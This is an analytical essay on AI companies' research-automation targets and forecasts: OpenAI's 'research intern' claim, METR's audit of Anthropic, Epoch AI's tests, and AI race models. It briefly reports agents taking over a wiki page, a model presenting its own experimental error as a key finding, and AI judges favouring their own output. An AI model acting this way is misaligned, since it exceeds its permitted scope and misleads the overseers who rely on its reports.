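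The success rates come closest to testing the definition of an intern. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. Two choices make the results hard to interpret:

- OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This makes sense, but it probably excludes many open-ended research tasks, where success is hardest to judge.
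- Researchers chose which tasks to hand over. They may have avoided tasks that they expected agents to fail, which would raise the success rate. As they came to trust the agents they may also have handed over harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Human interns also need help, and an intervention could be anything from a one-line reply to a complete change of plan, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But these tasks take a person a day at most, while OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days.

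Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing six hours' worth of work without help, and a three-day task consists of four such stretches. If the stretches are independent, the agent will finish the whole task without help about 6% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real tasks don't divide so neatly. But if the March phrase "by itself" had been the criterion for tasks of a few days, OpenAI's data would give little reason to think it had met the target.

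OpenAI's text gives no success rate for tasks of a few days, the only part of its definition with a number in it. The definition doesn't require any particular rate either, so a handful of successful three-day tasks would be enough if it is read literally. OpenAI very probably did have an intern in this sense by September 2026, but mostly because the definition is so easy to satisfy.

### OpenAI graded its own work

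Gear Live (2026) criticised the procedure because OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. It also noted that the definition depends heavily on qualifiers such as "well-defined", and that most of the evidence is about spending and volume. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics", and that it had failed to disclose an incident in which its agents took over a page on a German wiki. That failure is a reason to be careful with anything that only OpenAI can check.

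OpenAI did publish several facts that make the intern look worse, such as the interventions and the tiny share of planning. It called its measurements preliminary and warned that overall progress probably won't keep up with them. It explained in an appendix that "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure builders, and that the usage figures cover most but not all agent use. It also said that the easiest things to measure, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret.

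But OpenAI applied these caveats only to the individual statistics, not to its verdict. It never said what result would have led it to announce a miss. If agents had run for 1.5 workdays per human workday instead of 3.1, OpenAI could have written almost the same post.

The general impression among OpenAI's staff can't supply the missing evidence either, and OpenAI did not report a staff survey. METR (2026) examined a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 report on the risks of its models, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

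### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders could have examined OpenAI's research from within the company, as METR did at Anthropic that autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses a different question, how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, but it is the closest thing to an outside audit of automated research at a frontier developer.

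Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

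METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

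The figure falls to 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR tentatively guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

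Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees with the 80% figure because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, research goes about 1.5 times as fast, or twice as fast if the company also doubles its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would have good reason to buy more computing power, and that counting this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. One could reply that AI is still indirectly responsible if it was the reason for the purchase. It is similarly unclear how much of OpenAI's record number of experiments was due to AI rather than to extra computing power.

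The public can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say which conclusions depended on the redacted material. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. A check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety was also planned, but Anthropic cancelled it before METR had reached any conclusion.

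This is still much better than a company assessing itself, because METR had no target to hit. But METR was not completely independent. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Inside access probably affected the result substantially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration is much clearer when the unreleased models are included.

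AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the qualification "well-specified tasks". That omission matters because METR considered the link between benchmark scores and broader real-world ability uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

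### What Anthropic measured and what it expected

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is a better kind of measure of automated research than agent runtime, such as the 3.1 agent-workdays figure, because leading a piece of work is close to what people imagine when they hear "automated researcher". But Anthropic used ratings by its own models, so in a sense Claude was rating its own work.

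If 26% of the work stopped taking any human time, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For METR's estimate of a doubling to be right, AI must also help a lot with the work that people still lead, or something other than AI must contribute. If 26% counts as "a significant fraction", Anthropic had already reached in August 2026 what Altman and Pachocki thought OpenAI might have by March 2028, but their wording is so vague that this is weak evidence of who is ahead.

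Anthropic also has to judge its progress under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which plays a similar role to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic reaches the relevant capability threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

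On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

It makes no sense to declare a capability target met on this basis, because expecting to have an intern is different from having one. The same basis is reasonable for a safety threshold, because declaring the threshold crossed too early may waste some effort on safeguards, while declaring it too late could leave a dangerous system without them. A company should therefore have good evidence before it announces success, but take precautions on much weaker evidence.

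Companies may be tempted to do the opposite, because they benefit from announcing that they have hit a target, whereas crossing a threshold brings extra obligations. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company was less sure and said that it might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 overall, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

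METR and Anthropic had much of the same data but gave readers different impressions. None of this proves that Anthropic was trying to mislead anyone, since 1.97 is indeed less than 2. OpenAI's definition was vaguer, which left it even more room to choose what to emphasize.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI instead gave the best available models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round. For each task, staff listed the requirements they would apply to a human colleague. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI required 100%, so it counted all of these tasks as failures.

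GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A supervisor who knew the subject would probably have caught the mistake, but a system working alone might have built its next experiment on it, which is why these scores matter for automated research. The evaluated models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

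Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

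The AI systems also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be wary of AI judges, including OpenAI's classifier and the models used for Anthropic's 26% figure. OpenAI reduced the risk of biased judgments by counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's judgment that it met its target. Epoch AI tested whether a model could replace an employee, while OpenAI's intern only has to do well-defined tasks under direction, and supervisors often correct an intern's work. The two companies also used different tasks, and OpenAI's researchers can use models that outsiders don't have. Epoch AI has already partly automated basic chart-making, a task it removed from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

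The main lesson for OpenAI's target comes from Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI had a standard for its human staff before it tested the models, so the models could fail to meet it, and they did.

### What a checkable criterion would contain

OpenAI could have announced something like this in October 2025 (the numbers are invented):

> In September 2026, an outside assessor will pick 100 tasks at random from those that our researchers completed in August and that took a person two to five working days. Our system will attempt each task from the same starting point, with at most one hour of human help and $5,000 of computing. Reviewers who don't know who did the work will decide whether it is acceptable. We will have met our target if they accept at least 70, but we may totally fail.

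Choosing the tasks at random stops the company from picking ones that suit its system. Because people have already finished the tasks, the assessor can use a record of how long the work took instead of an estimate, but would have to make sure that the system couldn't find the human solution in the company's files. Choosing the tasks at the end stops anyone from training the system on them beforehand.

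The limit on human help defines "under human direction" precisely. On a three-day task, an hour of help is supervision, but a person who helps for two days has done most of the work. The computing budget would have made clear what Altman's remark about GPUs meant.

A pass mark of 70% is somewhat arbitrary, and a hundred tasks are too few to measure the success rate very precisely. A system that passes 70 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 78%. It would help to have human interns attempt some of the same tasks. If reviewers accepted only 60% of the interns' work, 70% would be an impressive result, but if they accepted 95%, the system would still be some way below the level of an intern.

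This test wouldn't show whether the intern accelerates research, which was Pachocki's original claim. The assessor could partly answer this by recording how long researchers spend instructing the intern and checking its results. If a three-day task needs a day of checking, the intern has saved two days. A better experiment would randomly choose which projects may use agents and compare their speed with that of the other projects, but few companies would agree to slow down half of their projects.

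Eleven months is a long time in AI, so a test written in October could be pointless by September. The company could then change the test, provided that it published both versions and the reason for the change before seeing any results. Secrecy is less of an obstacle, because a rival would learn nothing about how the system works from "they accepted 64 of 100". The company could keep the tasks private and let the assessor see them, much as Anthropic did with its internal data. The assessor would also need the right to publish the score, even a score of 64, on a date fixed in advance.

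## How other announced AI targets turned out

OpenAI announced a success based on its own definition of a research intern and its own measurements. How AI companies did on other targets with deadlines gives some idea of how far to trust such an announcement. Altman never named the earlier goals that OpenAI had missed, but the company looks likely to miss one it set in July 2023, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

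### The four-year alignment target

OpenAI assigned this problem to a new team called Superalignment. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that its existing methods relied on people supervising AI, and that people can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power.

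The team first needed a way to train this system on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, using other AI systems to help evaluate them. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods could detect them.

The automated alignment researcher was a capability target, much like the automated AI researcher that OpenAI now wants by March 2028. OpenAI also promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over the following four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). In the first paragraph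 of the announcement, OpenAI invited researchers and engineers to join, which is better evidence that companies use targets to recruit than anything Altman said in 2025.

OpenAI hedged this target too, writing that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". But it also said in a footnote that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This criterion is vague, because people in that community disagree about a lot and OpenAI didn't say how many of them it had to convince. Still, it meant OpenAI couldn't declare success on its own, as it had with the intern.

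The team lasted ten months. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned them. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more GPUs. Most of them thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned, but one said it had existed from the start. They all spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't comment. The basic account is probably right, though, because Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

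It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its commitment, because nobody had defined the 20%. Suppose that OpenAI had 10,000 GPUs in July 2023 (an invented number). One of Kahn's sources listed several things the promise could have meant:

- 20% each year, or 2,000 GPUs for all four years.
- 5% each year, or 500 GPUs for all four years.
- 1% or 2% for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth, or 100 to 200 GPUs followed by about 1,500.

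On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost no computing power by May 2024 without yet breaking its promise. It had also promised the computing power for work on the problem, not just for this team, and had written that it expected many teams to contribute. So in theory OpenAI could still keep its promise by July 2027. I doubt many of the researchers who read the announcement in 2023 understood it this way.

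Even on the most generous reading, the promise would have become less impressive over time, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total had doubled every year, 2,000 GPUs would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2.5% by the start of the fourth year.

The deadline for OpenAI's alignment target has not yet passed. Leike gave it as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview. But in October 2025, more than halfway through the four years, Pachocki said on OpenAI's livestream that the problem of giving AI the right values was "definitely not solved yet". OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is also eight months after the alignment deadline, although it had hoped to use a similar system to help solve alignment. Unless alignment research is much easier to automate than other AI research, the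 original schedule has slipped.

The Superalignment team's history shows that a company can change a target's chance of success after announcing it. Someone estimating in 2023 how hard alignment was might have overlooked the more immediate risk that OpenAI would give the GPUs to other teams. After the team's leaders left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe. They may have had good reasons for this change, but with the team gone, it is unclear who at OpenAI would have to explain missing the target in July 2027.

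### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He said AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, though programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

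Amodei was making a forecast, and he didn't say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean everyone's code, which is the natural reading, and thought thousands of jobs could disappear. In the same answer, Amodei had said that AI would make programmers more productive as long as they still had some parts of the work to do, but he expected AI to take over those parts eventually.

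Six months after Amodei's forecast, Futurism's *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said* called it "Not even close", but misquoted it as saying that AI would write essentially all code within three months, when Amodei had said twelve. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which gave the prediction an F. That grade is poor evidence because Claude had no special knowledge of how much code AI was writing around the world.

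Amodei disagreed with these verdicts. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was on many teams, but not uniformly.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the most careful attempt to check whether the forecast came true. Redwood charitably took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone and considered which code to count. In October 2025, according to the post, AI wrote about 90% of merged code (code added to a codebase that colleagues use) on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but more like 50% across the company. If scripts that were used once and thrown away also count, AI's share was probably closer to 90%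 than to 50%.

The same programmers can produce both figures. Suppose they merge 1,000 lines of code, half written by AI, and AI also writes 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts for them. AI has then written 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code (4,500 of 5,000 lines). Redwood Research preferred to count merged code because that is closer to what people usually mean by how much code an engineer writes. By that measure, the forecast was wrong at its deadline even for the company best placed to fulfil it.

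The estimates for Anthropic over the following year did not rise steadily:

| Date | Code counted | Share written by AI | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Code written at Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Code at Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" | Boris Cherny of Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Merged code at Anthropic | More than 80% | Anthropic |
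| September 2026 | Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | More than 90% | Anthropic |

Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, gave the January figure in a post on X, reported by Fortune (2026). A little over four months later, Anthropic said only that AI's share was more than 80% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Anthropic would hardly have put it that way if the share were close to 100%, and the share almost certainly hadn't fallen since January. So Cherny was probably either counting differently or exaggerating, and the same two explanations fit Amodei's remarks in 2025. Redwood Research had advised readers not to put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, and had asked Anthropic to publish an official figure and explain how it was measured.

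The September 2026 figure comes from Anthropic's amended S-1, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that code, engineers would themselves be writing four and a half times as much as they contributed in 2024, which is hard to believe. For them to write no more than they did then, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. So "more than 90%" may considerably understate Claude's share, or the two figures may measure different things.

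If the June and September figures are comparable, the AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code passed 90% about nine to twelve months after Amodei's deadline. Opinions of the forecast, which Claude had earlier given an F, improved in the meantime. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (March 2026), whose writer had marked the anniversary in a calendar expecting to laugh at the prediction, concluded that Amodei had been wrong mainly in putting it too simply.

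A Redwood Research post also tried to measure how wrong Amodei was. His forecast of three to six months suggests that he saw about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so a 35% chance of a miss. Someone who had put the chance of a miss at 80% would have given the actual outcome about 2.3 times as much probability. Forecasters measure this advantage in bits, where each bit is a factor of two, so it comes to log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. The post claimed slightly over one bit. This is a modest penalty, because events that a good forecaster considers 35% likely should happen about a third of the time. The post expressed more concern that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted the error.

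In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two. Although that is a small error for someone who has been forecasting AI progress since 2019, it is large for a forecast of three to six months. Allowing an extra two years would make almost any short-term forecast about AI count as a success.

### AGI by the end of 2026

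A more recent statement will be even harder to score. In August 2026, Altman told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). The deadline hasn't passed yet, but outsiders may not be able to test an internal system, and the criterion is whether Altman would call it AGI.

Altman has not used the term "AGI" consistently. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes a Forbes profile in which he said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes he had meant this as a "spiritual" statement, and that AGI would still require many medium-sized breakthroughs. On a podcast shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

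Brockman was less cautious. When reporters asked about Astra, he said, "I think we're there", but left it to readers to decide, according to The Next Web (2026). If he was right, OpenAI met Altman's year-end forecast within days, with a model that customers can use.

Others disagreed about whether Astra was AGI. Information Age reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, announced that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test Astra did very well on, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh was confident that an eight-year-old could beat Astra at something trivial. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, thought nobody could settle the question, because AGI has no definition stable enough to measure.

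If Altman says on New Year's Eve that OpenAI has AGI, this will mainly show that he has decided to say so. Saying that OpenAI doesn't have it would be more informative, because he would be admitting a miss that nobody else could prove.

### Ten statements compared

Several other statements have dates but no agreed way to judge them. According to Futurism, Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", but he didn't say how many companies. Agents had clearly changed the output of at least one programmer by January 2026, when Cherny was using Claude for all of his code and had submitted 22 sets of changes in one day.

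Fortune (2025) also quoted Altman as saying that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days is a little over eight years and nine thousand is almost twenty-five, so it will be many years before anyone can say the prediction was missed.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted in April 2025 that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within the next year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). He could have meant half the code, half the tasks or half the working hours, and outsiders could check the prediction only if Meta published its own data.

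Amodei gave more detail about his longer forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations. He expected that in two, three or perhaps four years, AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any work a person can do remotely, including tasks that take months. He was 70% or 80% confident, and this is the only statement in the table below with a numerical probability. Anthropic's 2025 expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research also discussed, falls at the early end of that range. In January 2026, Amodei made another short-term forecast, that AI might be able to handle most software engineering work within six to twelve months.

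The table shows how the ten statements stood in early December 2026.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Kind of statement | Deadline | Criterion | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment, using an automated alignment researcher | Research goal that includes a capability target | Mid-2027 | Convincing the machine learning and safety community | Not yet due; team disbanded in 2024 | Nobody yet |
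| OpenAI, July 2023 | Dedicate 20% of the computing power "secured to date" to this problem | Commitment | Mid-2027 | No schedule or method of counting | Not yet due; the team got far less than 20% | Kahn's sources |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | Forecast | End of 2025 | None | True of some programmers, otherwise unclear | No agreed judge |
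| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Forecast | September 2025 | A percentage, but of unspecified code | Missed; Anthropic reported over 90% of its own code a year later | Redwood Research and journalists; Amodei disagreed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code in twelve months | Forecast | March 2026 | The same unspecified code | Did not happen at Anthropic, judging by its June 2026 figure | Anthropic's own data |
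| Amodei, March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, with 70–80% confidence | Forecast | March 2027 to March 2029 | Any remote work, including tasks of several months | Not yet due | Nobody yet |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Forecast | Early 2027 | No precise test | Not yet due | Nobody yet |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI will do "maybe half the development" on one Meta project | Forecast | April 2026 | Half of an unspecified quantity | Unknown | Only Meta could |
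| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may handle most software engineering work | Forecast | January 2027 | None | Not yet due | Nobody yet |
| Altman, August 2026 | OpenAI will have an internal system that Altman would call AGI | Forecast | 31 December 2026 | Altman's choice of word | Not yet due | Only Altman can |

Four of the ten deadlines have passed, and none of the four statements was a clear success. Amodei's 90% forecast was a clear miss on most readings. His forecast about essentially all code didn't come true at Anthropic either, but he said "may", so it is hard to call him wrong. Nobody can properly score the statements by Altman and Zuckerberg. Four statements are too few to show that AI executives are always too optimistic, and AI did eventually write more than 90% of Anthropic's code.

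None of the ten statements was worded to include both a precise criterion and an outside judge. The alignment target had an outside judge but a vague test, and the 90% forecast left open what it was a percentage of. OpenAI's intern target was therefore fairly typical when the company announced it. It was unusual mainly because OpenAI later published a detailed account of why it thought it had succeeded.

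The table also contains very few real targets. Most entries are forecasts, and several concern the whole industry, which no single company controls. They are a poor guide to how often companies achieve goals they have organised their own research around. The alignment target is the closest comparison, and OpenAI stopped supporting the team responsible for it.

Five of the six open deadlines fall by the middle of 2027, so there will soon be more evidence. Amodei's forecasts will be especially interesting to check because they look six months, one year and several years ahead. If the short ones keep coming true about a year late, readers could reasonably add a year to the next one, or much more to the long ones if the error grows with the length of the forecast.

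### Which outcomes people hear about

These ten statements are not a random sample. Executives often talk about the future, and journalists report their boldest statements, which are also among the most likely to be wrong. People are less likely to judge vague statements later because they contain little to check.

People hear about only some of the outcomes. Companies have good reason to announce their successes, as OpenAI did in September 2026, and much less reason to mention the goals they missed. Critics tend to focus on the misses. Daring Fireball's writer marked Amodei's forecast in a calendar because it seemed likely to fail, and probably would not have marked one that seemed likely to come true.

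Suppose companies make 100 dated statements and 40 come true. The companies announce 30 of the successes and none of the failures, while critics write about 20 of the failures and none of the successes. Someone who reads only the companies' announcements will think the statements always come true, and someone who reads only the critics will think they never do. Even someone who reads both will find 30 successes in 50 cases, or 60%, when the true figure is 40%. If the critics wrote about more than 45 of the failures, that person's figure would be too low instead.

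The verdicts on the 90% forecast came from writers who each picked out one famous statement. To calculate a success rate, someone would have to record every dated statement when an executive makes it, famous or not, along with what would count as success, and then check each one on its due date. The hardest part would be deciding how to score statements like Altman's about agents. Leaving them out would let companies avoid failures by being vague, but counting them as failures would mark some companies down for predictions that came true.

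Strict scoring could also discourage companies from making any statements. Redwood Research worried that its own post would have this effect, since executives can avoid being wrong by not making predictions. Redwood encouraged Anthropic to make more forecasts for the next three to twelve months, with clear criteria. It wanted these forecasts to cover things that matter more than lines of code, such as which engineering tasks AI can do alone and how much it speeds up the company's engineers. The author also promised to make a point of praising chief executives who make such forecasts.

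## How announcements affect rival developers

These announcements can also affect what competitors do. Suppose a company planned to build an automated researcher by 2029 and then heard that OpenAI was aiming for March 2028. The company might give up and work on something else, hurry to get there first, or suggest that both companies slow down. Economists have models of all three responses, but most of these models assume that companies know more about each other than they could learn from a target.

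### Keeping customers and competitors away

Most research on discouraging competitors is about ordinary products. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, modelled a market in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it, and a better but incompatible product is coming. People who need something before the launch buy the old product unless they know the new one is worth waiting for.

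Suppose an old program has 1,000 users and gains 100 a month, and a new program will launch in five months. The new program can only succeed if the old one has fewer than 1,300 users at launch (all numbers are invented). If nobody knows about the launch, the old program will have 1,500 users by then and the new one will fail. If the company announces the launch today and all the would-be new users wait, the old program will still have 1,000 users and the new one will start with 500. Farrell and Saloner found that such an announcement can leave people worse off overall, because those who wait don't consider the users stranded on the old product.

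*Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) studied vaporware, meaning products that companies announce but deliver late or never. Using a game-theoretic model and data on the software industry, the paper concluded that some companies used vaporware deliberately to discourage competitors from entering a market. The bluff works only if competitors can't tell whether the product is coming, and a company that bluffs too often will lose this advantage.

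This research applies poorly to OpenAI's intern because OpenAI never offered to sell it. But a customer who expected to get a research intern in 2026, as TechRadar's writer mistakenly did, might have put off signing a long contract with another company. So a capability target could work as a product pre-announcement even if the company didn't intend it to.

A target date alone also seems unlikely to persuade Anthropic or Google to leave the field. A small company might be easier to discourage, since it could spend all its money on an automated researcher and then find that OpenAI had a better one. But at least one start-up has carried on. *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes Intology, a company whose goal is "to automate R&D". In 2026 it released a new version of its research software, Locus, which scored 44.7% on a test of how well AI systems can improve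 an existing model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% without special software around it. One start-up is limited evidence, especially as nobody can count the companies that decided not to start.

### Hurrying to get there first

A rival that thinks it can still win may respond to an announcement by taking more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of this. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff depends on how much the team minds losing to that rival.

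Take two teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster, and suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. In fact one team has 1.2 and the other has 0.9. How safe they are depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows anybody's capability, including its own, both take every precaution. Reducing safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 50.5%, but its AI would then have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Its chance of winning safely would fall slightly.
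- If each team knows only its own capability, it does best by giving up half of it for safety. The stronger team chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team can win only by being reckless, so it drops all its precautions. The stronger team can then afford a safety level of only 0.3, which is exactly its lead. It wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

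| What each team knows | Risk with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 | Average risk over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 40% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 42% |

The zeros depend on the numbers I chose. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, safety precautions would slow a team more relative to its skill, and even teams that knew nothing would accept a 50% risk. But Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that teams tend to be less safe when they know more about each other's capabilities.

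This conclusion can fail when one team is far ahead. If the two capabilities are 1.8 and 0.5 and both teams know this, the leader can take every precaution and still win. If it knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.9, because it couldn't be sure that its rival was so far behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that teams can invest more in safety when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners when they discover they are close. They also found that disclosure is more dangerous when the losing team's precautions matter more to the overall risk.

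A rival learns much less from a capability target than it would in these models. When Pachocki said that the intern was "quite close", a competitor could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was further ahead than it had thought, but it would have to allow for exaggeration, since OpenAI had little to lose by exaggerating. Its response would also depend on its own position, because one company might conclude from the same sentence that it was just behind, and another that it had no chance.

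People seem to take risks when they fear losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but added to a risk capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and people's general attitude to risk. But the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Participants also responded to their opponents' actions rather than to announced targets.

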